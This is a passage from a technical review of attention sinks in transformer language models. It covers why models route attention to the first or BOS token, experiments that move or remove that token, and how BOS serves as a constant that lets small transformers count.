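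Before the swap, the rate at position 16 was close to zero in all three models. Afterwards, both the first position and position 16 had sinks. The two rates can add up to more than 100% because a head can give more than 0.3 of its attention to each of two tokens. In the Llama models, either being first or being BOS is enough to make a token a sink. In Mistral, most of the sink moved with BOS.

Next, Kiya and colleagues left out BOS and gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position. The sink rate fell by at most 2.4 percentage points in the two Llama models and Qwen2 7B, and rose slightly in Pythia 1B. The first rotary position is therefore not what marks the token. This test changed only the key's rotation, and only within 64 positions, so it doesn't show that a sink will survive the much larger rotations in a long text.

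Finally, they forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself, as Li and colleagues had done at index 10. Its sink rate rose from below 1% to 84.0% in Llama 2 7B, 74.2% in Llama 3.2 3B, 50.9% in Qwen2 7B and 47.0% in Pythia 1B. In Mistral it rose only from 3.7% to 15.1%. Forcing self-attention in three early layers produced at least 90% of the full effect in every model, while forcing it in the middle or late layers had almost no effect. The first few layers thus determine which token the model uses as a sink.

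Kiya and colleagues attribute the effect to the unmixed value, not to self-attention itself. A token surrounded by copies of itself also receives an unmixed value, which helps explain why repeated tokens disturb sinks.

It is less clear why Mistral differs. Peng and colleagues also found that its sink depends almost entirely on BOS, and they suggest that sliding-window attention is the reason. With a sliding window, each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, so later tokens in a long training text cannot attend to its start, and a mark based on being first would often be useless. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training otherwise identical models with and without a window.

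### Pretraining with and without BOS

If being first is enough to make a token a sink, a model trained without BOS should still develop one. Peng and colleagues trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters with and without BOS on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The last column shows their average accuracy on six tests of language understanding, common sense and science.

| Training | Tokens | Sink rate | Average accuracy |
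|---|---|---|---|
| With BOS | 20 billion | 36.3% | 51.2% |
| Without BOS | 20 billion | 10.3% | 51.4% |
| With BOS | 100 billion | 76.6% | 58.1% |
| Without BOS | 100 billion | 79.9% | 58.2% |

The model with BOS developed its sink earlier, but the other model had caught up by 100 billion tokens. Their scores hardly differed at either stage. On individual tests, the gap reached 2.5 percentage points after 20 billion tokens, but neither model was consistently ahead. With one training run per condition, differences of this size could be due to chance.

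Peng and colleagues attribute the delay to what the model has to predict at the first position. After BOS, the best prediction is always how often each token begins a text. After an ordinary word, the best prediction depends on that word, so training keeps moving the first token's vector towards its content. To test this idea, they trained models that did not have to predict anything at BOS, which should have helped the sink to form. The sink rate rose from 33.2% to 57.3% at one of three learning rates but fell at the other two.

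They also argue that models benefit from forming a sink early. The BOS comparison gives this little support, since the model with more than three times the sink rate at 20 billion tokens scored no better. The comparison also doesn't show that a trained model can work without its sink, because both models eventually had one.

### Separating massive activations from sinks

In Llama 2 and GPT-2, massive activations carry the mark from the early layers to the keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether a sink needs them by varying the design and training of their 7-billion-parameter models. The changes to normalisation described earlier greatly reduced massive activations but left strong sinks. In the standard design, each block adds its output directly to the residual stream, so one feed-forward network can write an entry in the thousands. Normalising each block's output as well as its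 input limits how much the block can add, so the model has to mark the token with smaller values.

Other changes moved the two measures in opposite directions.

| Change | Largest activation | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% |
| Twice as much training data | 1,848 | 63.3% |
| Single linear layer as feed-forward network | 688 | 58.9% |

Weight decay is routinely used during training to pull parameters towards smaller values. Without it, the largest activation more than tripled while sinks became less common. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain that once a few entries dominate a token's vector, normalisation already makes the vector nearly constant, so larger entries add little. Activation size and sink rate diverged even more in a model trained only to predict tokens with a long context before them, which had activations above 42,000 and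 a sink rate of 8.0%.

Peng and colleagues produced strong sinks by marking the first token themselves. They reserved 16 dimensions of the residual stream for it, set those dimensions to zero for every other token, and set the first token's remaining dimensions to zero. At the lowest learning rate, the sink rate rose from 54% to about 71%, even though the first token's vector was much shorter than in the standard model. A head needs a reliable difference between the first token and the rest, but not necessarily a large one.

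The order of events in one trained model agrees with this. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) recorded the first layer at which at least half of the heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention. In Qwen3, this was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for 40 others, but the extreme activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups. The activation therefore cannot have caused the initial sink in the group of 10, though it may have helped to maintain it, since Yang and Song note that early sinks do not always last.

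A trained model that learned to mark its sink token with massive activations still depends on them. Setting them to zero removes the mark, which is one likely reason for the collapse that Sun, Chen and colleagues observed in Llama 2.

### Which input changes remove the mark

When a model marks the token with nothing before it, the effect of deleting that token depends on how the program deletes it, even though the remaining text is the same. Programs that generate text store the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If the program discards the first token's stored key and value, no other token can replace it as the sink, because the model computed the remaining keys while those tokens still had predecessors. If the program instead runs the shortened text through the model again, the new first token attends only to itself and should become the sink.

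In GPT-2, the sink also depends on how positions are numbered. If a text starts with the vector for position 2, the sink nearly disappears, even though the first token still attends only to itself. Rerunning a shortened text should therefore restore the sink only if the program numbers the tokens from 1 again.

A cue based on identity has the opposite weaknesses. Mistral should lose most of its sink whenever a program omits BOS, even if the model processes the whole text from scratch. Llama responds to both cues, so omitting BOS should do less damage, but a second BOS in the middle of the input can create a second sink, for example where a program has joined two documents.

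Adding text at the end does not remove these marks, because the first token's vector does not depend on later tokens. If a sink loses attention on a long input, the cause must be the later tokens' queries, the rotation between those tokens and the sink, or the number and scores of the competing keys.

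## What models use the constant for

Researchers have proposed three main uses for attention sinks, and the damage when a sink fails would depend on which use applies. A sink may let a head switch off when it has nothing to contribute, in which case failure would cause the head to add unwanted content to the residual stream. It may keep information from mixing too much across tokens, so that without it a small change to one word would spread further through the text. Or it may label groups of tokens for later layers, which would then lack information about which tokens belong together if the sink failed.

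### Switching a head off

Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In their example, BOS had the shortest value vector in the text and the apostrophe had the longest. The head therefore makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise. They note that this holds only for inputs like those in training, because softmax will eventually spread out the attention in both cases as the text grows.

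Some heads switch off for an entire type of text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B that attends to many different tokens in computer code but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Setting the head's output to zero raised prediction error substantially on code but barely changed it on Wikipedia.

A change of subject can affect which heads use the sink without changing the overall sink rate, because some heads can switch off while others switch on. This is consistent with the finding of Gu and colleagues that the sink rate is almost the same for 17 kinds of text.

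To study how such heads develop, Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial language of 64 characters. Three characters were triggers, each followed by a copy of the character that preceded it. After any other character, the next one was drawn from fixed probabilities that depended only on the current character. The feed-forward network learned these probabilities, and the single attention head learned to copy. At non-trigger characters, the head attended mostly to BOS. Removing the head's output did not affect predictions there, but made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing.

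The sink's attention score kept rising, and its value vector kept shrinking, long after the model had solved the task. Guo and colleagues explain this as mutual reinforcement. When the value vector is small, the model can put unneeded attention on the sink with little effect on the output, so training raises the sink's score. The more attention the sink receives, the more its value vector disturbs the output, so training shrinks the vector further. For a simplified version of the model, they proved that the score grows logarithmically with training time if the value vector is small and constant. They saw similar changes across checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an open language model, though they tracked only one short prompt.

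The simplified model can also reach the lowest possible error without a strong sink, if the sink's value vector exactly cancels the contribution of the other tokens. This works only because the analysis assumes that every text contains the same number of each character. In real text these counts vary, so no fixed vector could cancel the other tokens' contribution in every text, whereas a high sink score would suppress it regardless of the counts.

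If models use sinks to turn attention off, a model with a built-in way to do this should not need them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by adding gates to their 7-billion-parameter models. The gates are learned factors that scale the output of attention.

| Gate | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| One per channel, set by the token's current vector | 4.5% | 10.0 |
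| One per head, set by the token's current vector | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| One for all heads, set by the token's current vector | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| One per head, the same for every input | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Set by the token's position | 41.1% | 10.1 |
| Set by the token's initial embedding | 31.1% | 10.0 |

Sinks almost disappeared only when the gate depended on context and acted on heads or channels separately. A fixed gate for each head made little difference, further evidence that the sink's main contribution is not a constant. Su and colleagues regard the success of gates as strong causal support for the no-op theory. Their success is good evidence that models form sinks because they lack another way to scale a head's output, but it does not explain why scaling is useful. A gate that turns off a head also stops that head from mixing tokens.

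### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax attention cannot perform one simple task of this kind without a sink. The input consists of BOS, a number of ordinary tokens, and one trigger token at a random position j. Three entries in each token's vector identify it as BOS, trigger or ordinary. The remaining entries hold random content, except in BOS, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, leaving out BOS:

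yⱼ = (x₂ + x₃ + … + xⱼ) / (j − 1)

At every other position, it must output zero.

The theorem concerns every single-layer softmax model that does this accurately. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that, if the model's worst-case error is at most η, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

αᵢ₁ ≥ 1 − ε at every position i other than the trigger

So as the error approaches zero, the share of attention on BOS approaches 100%.

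The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an ordinary token gives a substantial share of its attention to other ordinary tokens. Its output must still be close to zero, so the value matrix must map those tokens' content to nearly zero. (Several values could also cancel out, but the proof rules this out by considering shorter texts.) At the trigger, however, the model needs the same content and must get it through the same value matrix. Two texts that differ only in the content of one such token would then produce nearly the same output at the trigger, although the correct averages differ. BOS is the only token whose value vector can be zero without losing content that the model needs.

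The result depends on the softmax constraint. It extends to any attention whose weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount, and in which adding a token never increases the weight on another. ReLU attention does not meet the first condition because it replaces negative scores with zero and does not constrain the sum of the weights, so they can all be zero at once. Ran-Milo constructed a one-layer ReLU model that performs the task perfectly with no attention on BOS.

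As the theory predicts, when both were trained on 16-token inputs, a one-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention on BOS at positions other than the trigger, while a ReLU model of similar accuracy put almost none there. Guo and colleagues also found that ReLU attention prevented sinks in their copying task.

The theorem is much narrower than the paper's title. It applies to a single attention head with no feed-forward network, residual connection or position encoding, and to inputs of a fixed length. For a stack of such layers, it guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink for at least one token. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head had no sink. No one has established how many heads in real language models perform trigger-conditional tasks, although the apostrophe head clearly does something similar.

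For heads that act only when a trigger appears, the proof shows that losing the sink leaves no harmless place for attention the rest of the time, because every remaining token has content that the head needs when the trigger appears. Retraining could move the sink elsewhere, but a model that loses its sink during use is not retrained first.

### Limiting over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks, by making many heads inactive, slow the loss of differences between tokens across the whole network. Over many layers, or across a long text, repeated averaging can make the tokens' vectors so similar that the model can no longer distinguish them. In simplified transformers without residual connections or nonlinear functions, the differences shrink exponentially with depth.

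They measure mixing by the effect of a small change in token i's initial vector on token j's final vector. For a model with three layers, their upper bound on this effect is:

‖∂xⱼ⁽³⁾ / ∂xᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ C³ × Σ(over a, b) ᾱ₃(j, b) × ᾱ₂(b, a) × ᾱ₁(a, i)

Here ᾱ₂(b, a) is the attention from token b to token a in layer 2, summed over all heads. It includes an extra term when a and b are the same token, because the residual connection carries each token's vector forward. C limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. Each product in the sum corresponds to a route the change can take from token i to token j, and each extra layer adds one factor to the product.

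The causal mask prevents a change that starts after the first token from passing through the first token. Attention to the first token therefore reduces the weight of every route the change can take. For example, suppose a model has one head per layer and every token gives the first token a share s of its attention. The total weight of the routes from all tokens after the first to token j then grows by a factor of 2 − s per layer, with 1 − s coming from attention and 1 from the residual connection. After ten layers, the total is 1,024 if s is zero, but only about 6 if s is 0.8.

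This is an upper limit on the model's sensitivity, and its actual sensitivity may be lower. The derivation also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a word can change them.

To check the idea in a real model, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare and changed "greatest writer" to "best writer", which kept the token count the same. The effect of this edit spread much more through the model's vectors when they removed BOS, and the attention patterns they plotted became much smoother. In another test, they asked the model to add up increasingly long lists of numbers. The final vectors were more spread out with BOS than without it, and the gap widened as the lists grew.

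These results agree with the over-mixing account, but they come from one model, and the first involves one word in one paragraph. A larger problem is that removing BOS can disrupt a model in many ways, and the greater sensitivity could result from this general disruption. In separate experiments by the same team, removing BOS sharply increased the prediction error of small models trained with BOS always as the first token. A fairer test would repeat the word change in models that never relied on sinks, such as the gated models above, to see whether they limit mixing by other means.

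Over-mixing across layers cannot be the only reason for sinks, because they also form in the one-layer models studied by Guo and colleagues and by Ran-Milo. But over-mixing is compatible with the no-op account, since a head that adds nothing also does no mixing. Barbero and colleagues themselves describe the apostrophe head as an approximate no-op. The no-op account explains why an individual head uses a sink, while over-mixing may explain why large models benefit from having so many inactive heads.

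### Labelling groups of tokens

In both of these accounts, the sink is useful because it adds little or nothing. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that some sinks add information through a "catch, tag, and release" process. A sink in the middle of a text attracts attention from the tokens after it. The head then adds the sink's value vector to each of these tokens, which marks them as a group. The mark stays in the residual stream, where later layers can use it.

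They illustrate this with a two-layer model that averages only the numbers after a separator. For the sequence 4, 9, [SEP], 2, 6, the correct answer is 4. The model represents each number x as (x, −1) and the separator as (0, −s), where s is very large. In the first layer, the 2 and the 6 attend almost entirely to the separator, and the value matrix adds about s to their second entries. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all tokens with a large second entry, so it averages 2 and 6 and ignores 4 and 9.

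The paper's theorem proves only that a particular choice of parameters works. Other solutions remain possible, so the theorem does not establish the abstract's claim that tasks like averaging "necessitate" this mechanism. Ran-Milo's theorem is stronger in this respect because it covers every sufficiently accurate model of a given type.

In an early layer of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found a head with two sinks, and the head's outputs clustered according to which sink each token attended to. Layer 17 showed a similar grouping. This evidence from a trained model is only suggestive, because tokens from different parts of a text may also cluster due to differences in position or subject.

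Zhang and colleagues also compressed the model by half using three methods, OATS, Wanda and SparseGPT. Only OATS preserves the low-rank structure of the weight matrices, which they found to be responsible for the sinks. The models compressed with the other two methods lost some of their sinks. All three compressed models scored similarly on a multiple-choice knowledge test when the prompt contained no worked examples, but the OATS model's lead grew as the number of examples increased to five. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sinks help the model separate one example from the next. However, the compression methods alter weights throughout the model, so something other than the sinks could explain the gap.

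A sink on the first token cannot separate groups in this way, because it would give every later token the same label. Zhang and colleagues accept the no-op and bias explanations for that sink and apply their own only to later sinks. But tokens with massive activations have almost identical vectors after normalisation, so two later sinks on such tokens would add nearly the same vector, and a model could not easily use them as different labels.

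Fesser and colleagues tested more directly whether switching off and sharing information are separate functions. They trained image models with and without gates and counted both kinds of sink. Gates reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. When they also added a separate pathway for shared information and penalised attention for carrying it, broadcast sinks fell to 0.53 per image. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, was 60.2% for the original model, 61.0% with gates and 60.6% with both changes.

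An off switch therefore replaced one kind of sink but not the other. As described earlier, exchanging the value vectors of broadcast sinks between images had little effect, so most of what these sinks add is constant across images.

Few sinks of any kind remained in the gated language models described above, even though the measure counted sinks anywhere in the first half of a 64-token text, not just on the first token. Labelling probably explains few of the sinks near the start of a text in those models, but it could still matter later in documents with many delimiters.

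### Does long or short context produce sinks?

Over-mixing should be worse in longer texts, so Barbero and colleagues predicted that models trained on longer contexts would form more sinks. They trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each and varied only the length of the training sequences. The model trained on 128-token sequences had almost no sinks. Sinks became much more common as the training sequences got longer, before levelling off. All the models reached similar validation losses.

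Sun, Canziani and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that sinks are a by-product of training on short contexts. They varied which positions in the training sequences counted towards the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. For instance, a model trained on positions 1,024 to 4,096 was not directly trained to predict tokens near the start of a text.

| Positions included in the loss | Sink rate | Largest activation |
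|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Increasing the maximum length hardly affected the sink rate, but excluding the early positions reduced it sharply. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain that sinks help some heads focus on nearby words by drawing attention away from distant ones, and that this is less useful in a model trained only on long contexts. That explanation is puzzling, because a token at position 3,000 has far more distant text before it than one at position 300.

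The two sets of results can probably be reconciled, and the amount of training may explain part of the difference. Barbero and colleagues report that sinks developed faster with longer contexts and expect them to become stronger with more training. The models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues were trained on 20 times as many tokens, which may have given sinks time to form even with short contexts. Similarly, sink rates with and without BOS differed greatly at 20 billion training tokens, but the difference had disappeared by 100 billion. The models also differed greatly in size, and the shortest context in the larger ones was 256 tokens, not 128.

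The low sink rates in the lower half of the table may be largely a product of the measurement, because both teams measured sinks only in the first 64 tokens of a text. In the models trained on later positions, those tokens never counted towards the loss, so training shaped them only indirectly, through the keys and values they supplied to later tokens. The low rates show that early tokens in these models rarely use a sink, but tokens thousands of positions later might still do so. The very large activations hint at this, since they suggest that the models still mark some token as special.

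On this reading, both teams' measurements can be correct, but neither supports a general claim about context length. Nor does the increase that Barbero and colleagues found favour the over-mixing account over the no-op account. A head that needs to switch off among 2,048 tokens instead of 128 must give the sink a score about 2.8 higher to keep the same share of attention on it, which could also strengthen the sink in short texts. To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure sink weight at the positions each model was trained on. If late tokens in the long-context models did not use a sink, that would count against the over-mixing account, which predicts that they need one most.

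## Counting against a constant: which token, which failure

Removing the sink disrupts a language model in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from losing a constant. The effect is easier to trace in a small model with a single task. In *Contextual Counting*, Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to count symbols and identified the token that each one used as a constant. Models with similar accuracy on familiar inputs used different tokens, and each model failed when the number of its constant tokens changed.

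### The task and the two shifts

Each input is a sequence of 512 zeros, ones and square brackets. Four pairs of brackets mark separate regions, and the model must count the ones in each region. In this shorter example with two regions, the correct answers are 2 and 1:

0 1 [ 1 0 1 ] 1 0 [ 0 1 ] 0

Each model has an encoder, which reads the sequence, and a decoder, which receives a label for each region and returns a probability for every possible count. Both have one layer with one attention head. In the main experiments the decoder has no feed-forward network, so its scores for the possible counts are a weighted sum of vectors from the tokens it attends to. This makes it possible to calculate each token's contribution to the answer.

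Golkar and colleagues trained every configuration three times from different random starting points. They scored the four regions separately, because a model can learn to count in some regions and not in others. Each configuration therefore has 12 results, but from only three independent training runs. The best models with a causal mask in the encoder were right nearly 100% of the time, while models without the mask did very poorly.

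The researchers then either shortened the sequence to 300 tokens or reduced the number of regions from four to three. Only a few of the accurate models stayed accurate on the shorter sequences. Some models worked under both changes, while others fell to chance under only one.

### Why softmax attention needs something to count against

Suppose the decoder attends only to the n ones in a region. If they all have the same score and the same value vector v, each gets a weight of 1/n, and the output is:

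o = n × (1/n) × v = v

The output is the same for one token as for fifty, because softmax has divided out the count.

Now suppose the decoder also attends to a BOS token with value vector b. The output becomes:

o = p × v + (1 − p) × b, where p = n / (n + γ)

p is the total share of attention on the ones, and γ is the attention weight on BOS relative to the weight on a single one. If γ is 10, p is 0.09 when n is 1, 0.50 when n is 10 and 0.83 when n is 50. The output now depends on n because the number of ones changes while the number of BOS tokens stays the same.

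*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for p in a one-layer model that counts the spaces in a text. It also proves that attention without the softmax denominator can count exactly, with parameters that do not depend on the text's length. The difficulty therefore comes from softmax, as in the trigger task described earlier.

Experiments in *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) support this argument. One-layer models had to report how often each symbol occurred in a sequence of ten symbols drawn from an alphabet of 32. One softmax model with a BOS token was 99.9% accurate with only two hidden units in its feed-forward network. Softmax models without BOS came close to 100% only when they had at least as many hidden units as the alphabet had symbols.

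Behrens and colleagues tested what information the feed-forward network used by giving it artificial mixtures of token vectors with varying amounts of BOS. The predicted count changed with the amount of BOS, regardless of which other symbols were in the mixture, so in this model the share of BOS encodes the count.

The larger models without BOS probably also relied on a constant, the sequence length. Every input had ten tokens, so a symbol that made up 30% of the input occurred three times. In a sequence of 20 tokens, the same share would mean six occurrences. The researchers trained separate models for other lengths, so their results do not show what happens when the length changes after training.

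### How the most robust model counts

The model that did best on both the original inputs and the changed ones had a causal mask, a BOS token and no position encoding. In its encoder, each one attends only to the brackets that precede it, which tells it which region it is in. If it attends to them equally, its output is:

(n₍ × v₍ + n₎ × v₎) / (n₍ + n₎)

In this formula, n₍ and n₎ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far, and v₍ and v₎ are their value vectors. Opening brackets make up all earlier brackets in the first region, two-thirds in the second, three-fifths in the third and four-sevenths in the fourth. In the gap after each region, they make up half. Each position therefore gets a label that depends on its region but not on the length of the sequence or how many regions follow.

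The decoder uses these labels to attend to the ones in the requested region, and it also attends to BOS. Golkar and colleagues found that a simple formula closely matched the model's scores for the possible counts:

scores = n × a₁ × u₁ + a_BOS × u_BOS

Here a₁ is the attention weight on a single one and a_BOS is the weight on BOS. The vectors u₁ and u_BOS are what these tokens contribute to the scores after the final linear layers. One vector gives higher scores to larger counts and the other to smaller counts, so their weighted sum peaks in between. As n grows, the ones receive a larger share of the attention, and the peak moves to higher counts.

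The peak also gets wider as n grows, probably because large counts give similar values of p and so are hard to tell apart. If γ is 10, going from one to two ones raises p by 0.076, but going from 50 to 51 raises it by only 0.003. Shaffy and colleagues found that if a model reads off the count with a linear function and rounds it to the nearest whole number, γ must grow with the square of the maximum length to keep every count in the range where the steps are almost equal. If the model instead has a separate score for every count, as here, its parameters can stay small, but in their constructions the winning score's lead shrinks as the maximum length grows.

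This circuit needs more from its bias token than language models seem to need from their sinks. Gu and colleagues found that a learned key with a value of zero could fully replace the first token as a sink. In the counting formula, setting u_BOS to zero would leave only the ones' contribution, p × u₁. Changing p would scale every score by the same factor, so the same count would always score highest. The counting head therefore needs both a key bias, which makes the ones compete for attention, and a nonzero value bias, which moves the peak.

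### Three tokens in the same role

The most accurate model without position encoding or BOS has almost the same encoder, but its decoder attends to the ones and to the closing brackets. The closing brackets contribute nearly the same vector to the scores as BOS does in the other model. Every training sequence had exactly four closing brackets, so they were as constant as BOS. This model still counted correctly in shorter sequences, which also had four closing brackets, but failed when there were only three regions.

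Other models used the zeros. The digits were random, so zeros made up about half of every sequence, or roughly 256 tokens in training. These models still worked with three regions, because removing a pair of brackets barely changes the number of zeros. They failed on the shorter sequences, which had only about 150 zeros. Golkar and colleagues note that image models also use low-information parts of their input as bias terms.

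A BOS token is a reliable constant, but it prevents these failures only if the model learns to use it, and training does not guarantee that. In a version whose decoder had a feed-forward network, the trained model used the closing brackets instead of BOS, even though BOS was available.

A model without BOS can still use a reliable constant, because every region has exactly one opening bracket, whatever the length of the sequence or the number of regions. In a theoretical construction by Golkar and colleagues, the decoder attends to a single region and compares the contribution of that region's ones with that of its opening bracket. Such a model would cope with both changes, but the trained models they describe in detail did not work this way.

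During training, BOS occurred once in every sequence and the closing bracket four times, so a model could count equally well against either constant. Zeros were slightly less reliable because their number varied at random, with a standard deviation of about 11. Changing the inputs is the only way to tell which constant a model has learned to use.

### How large the error should be

The formula for p can be extended to estimate the size of each error. This calculation is an illustration and not a result from Golkar and colleagues. Suppose the decoder attends to n ones and to B identical bias tokens, each with ρ times the attention weight of a single one. The share of attention on the ones is then:

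p = n / (n + Bρ)

Suppose also that the model's answer depends only on p. This is true of the scoring formula above if the decoder attends to nothing else. During training, the model learns to convert p into a count for the number of bias tokens in the training data, B(train):

estimate = B(train) × ρ × p / (1 − p)

On a test input with B(test) bias tokens, p / (1 − p) equals n / (B(test) × ρ). Substituting this gives:

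estimate = n × B(train) / B(test)

The relative weight ρ cancels out, so the size of the error depends only on how much the number of bias tokens has changed. For a region with 12 ones, the estimates are:

| Bias token | Training inputs | Length 300 | Three regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Closing bracket | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Zero | 12 | about 20 | about 12 |

When four closing brackets become three, the estimate rises by a third, from 12 to 16. When 256 zeros become 150, it rises to 12 × 256/150, or about 20. Errors of this size would make nearly every answer wrong, which fits the observed fall to chance.

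The formula also predicts that a model counting against zeros will be somewhat inaccurate even on its training distribution. The number of zeros typically varies by 11 at random, which changes the estimate by about 4%. That is half a token for a region with 12 ones and two tokens for a region with 50.

Real models may depart from the formula. For example, they may not attend equally to all the closing brackets, so losing the fourth might matter more or less than losing a quarter of the total.

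### How strong the evidence is

The results support a causal explanation more directly than most evidence from language models does. The two circuits described above have very similar encoders, and neither shift should affect how they label the ones. The causal mask prevents a fourth region from influencing tokens in the first three. Shortening the sequence does not affect the labels either, because they depend only on brackets. That leaves the number of bias tokens as the most likely cause of the failures.

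However, the models also came from separate training runs and could differ in other ways. A more direct test would restore the missing constant without changing the task. For a model that uses closing brackets, a researcher could add one unpaired closing bracket after the third region. For a model that uses zeros, the researcher could pad the end of a short sequence until it has about 256 zeros. If the explanation is right, accuracy should recover in both cases. Golkar and colleagues do not report such a test.

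They also tested only shorter inputs, partly because models with learned position vectors cannot process positions beyond those in training. Longer inputs matter more for language models, which often fail on texts longer than those they were trained on. By the ratio formula, a model that counts against zeros should output about six for a region with 12 ones if the sequence is twice as long as in training. A model that uses BOS should be unaffected, provided the counts stay within the range it has learned.

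Golkar and colleagues did not investigate why training produces one solution rather than another, but they found that position encoding matters. Models with rotary embeddings were much more likely to learn a good solution than models with no position encoding (NoPE), and they did much better with three regions. The best rotary model had the same circuit as the best NoPE model, and relied mainly on the parts of the query and key that rotate most slowly, where position has little effect. It is unclear why rotary embeddings make this circuit easier to find. Varying the number of regions and the length during training might also help, because closing brackets and zeros would then no longer be constant.

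No one seems to have published a test of the bias-token explanation in a large language model. Golkar and colleagues gave GPT-4o the task, and its accuracy when answering directly fell from 19% on sequences of 128 tokens to 2% on sequences of 512. This test measured only how well GPT-4o counts, so it can't identify which tokens the model counts against.

Later studies of counting in larger models address other questions. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found that Google's Gemini and Gemma models counted worse as the number of different symbols grew. They attribute this to crowding, because a vector space has room for only a limited number of clearly separate directions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text to decide when to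 start a new line. They found that the model represents the count as a position along a curved surface, which describes how it stores the count but not the constant behind it.

### BOS as a reference for position

A NoPE model can use the same principle to work out where a token is in the text. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* proves this with a construction in which one entry of each token's vector is 1 for BOS and 0 for every other token. A head in the first layer gives all tokens the same key, so the token at position t attends equally to t tokens. If the value vector contains only the marked entry, the output is:

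(1 + 0 + 0 + … + 0) / t = 1/t

The feed-forward network can then convert 1/t into t. BOS is a bias token here but not a sink, because its share of attention is no larger than any other token's.

The construction shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. In the same paper's comparison of trained models, the attention patterns of NoPE models most resembled those of models with T5's relative encoding, which adjusts attention scores according to the distance between tokens. This suggests that NoPE models learn to use position, but it does not show that they get it from BOS.

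The last step, from 1/t to t, also becomes harder as the text gets longer. The outputs at positions 1 and 2 differ by 0.5, but those at positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by about one millionth. Yehudai and colleagues studied a counting method that requires the same conversion and proved that a feed-forward network with one hidden layer needs a width proportional to n to distinguish all the counts up to n. A network of fixed size that has learned the conversion for short texts therefore cannot keep it accurate at every length, even though BOS is unchanged.

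*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2025) shows both the value of BOS and its limits. In one task, the model read a run of identical tokens and had to output the count so far at each token, starting again after every tenth. The table gives the results for four-layer models.

| Position encoding | Training range, no BOS | Training range, with BOS | Longer inputs, with BOS |
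|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 11.8% | 100% | 8.6% |
| RoPE | 11.8% | 100% | 41.6% |

Without BOS, neither model could learn the task. All the tokens had the same value vector, so the average was the same however many there were. Rotary embeddings did not help, because they change only the queries and keys. Adding BOS solved the problem within the training range but not beyond it. Length generalisation therefore requires both a stable constant and a learned rule that correctly converts attention shares into counts, even for shares the model has never seen.

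Position vectors can also serve as the reference. Models that add one to each token reached 100% on this task without BOS. With two or more layers, they also reached 100% on longer inputs when the vectors were learned or followed a fixed wave pattern. The vectors make the tokens different, so the average is no longer the same at every position.

NoPE and RoPE models also learned some of the other counting tasks without BOS. In several of these, the sequence began with a number that set where the count started, and Chang and Bisk suggest that this first token served as BOS. They also found that a one-layer NoPE model could learn to recognise the first token in inputs of mixed symbols using only the causal mask. Later layers could then use that token as a reference, much as language models trained without BOS turn an ordinary first word into a sink.

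### BOS as a source of pseudo-counts

Counting in language modelling usually serves to predict the next token. An induction head finds earlier places in the text where the current context occurred and predicts the token that followed. If the last two tokens are "New York" and earlier occurrences of this pair were followed by "City" twice and "Times" once, a strict count gives "City" a probability of two-thirds, "Times" one-third, and every other word zero. Three examples are too few to justify such confidence. Older statistical language models therefore used additive smoothing, which adds a small number α, called a pseudo-count, to the count for every word in the vocabulary.

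D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that a BOS token allows an induction head to do the same. In their two-layer construction, the head attends equally to every exact match of the current context and gives a fixed additional weight to BOS. The value of BOS is spread evenly over the vocabulary. If N is the number of matches, N(m) is the number followed by token m, and V is the size of the vocabulary, the predicted probability of m is:

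P(m) = (N(m) + α) / (N + αV)

BOS has the same effect as αV additional matches, divided equally among all possible continuations. For example, with a vocabulary of five tokens and α = 1, BOS counts as five matches. If there are three real matches, two followed by A and one by B, the predictions are 3/8 for A, 2/8 for B and 1/8 for each of the other three tokens. If there are no real matches, all the attention goes to BOS and every token gets a probability of 1/5.

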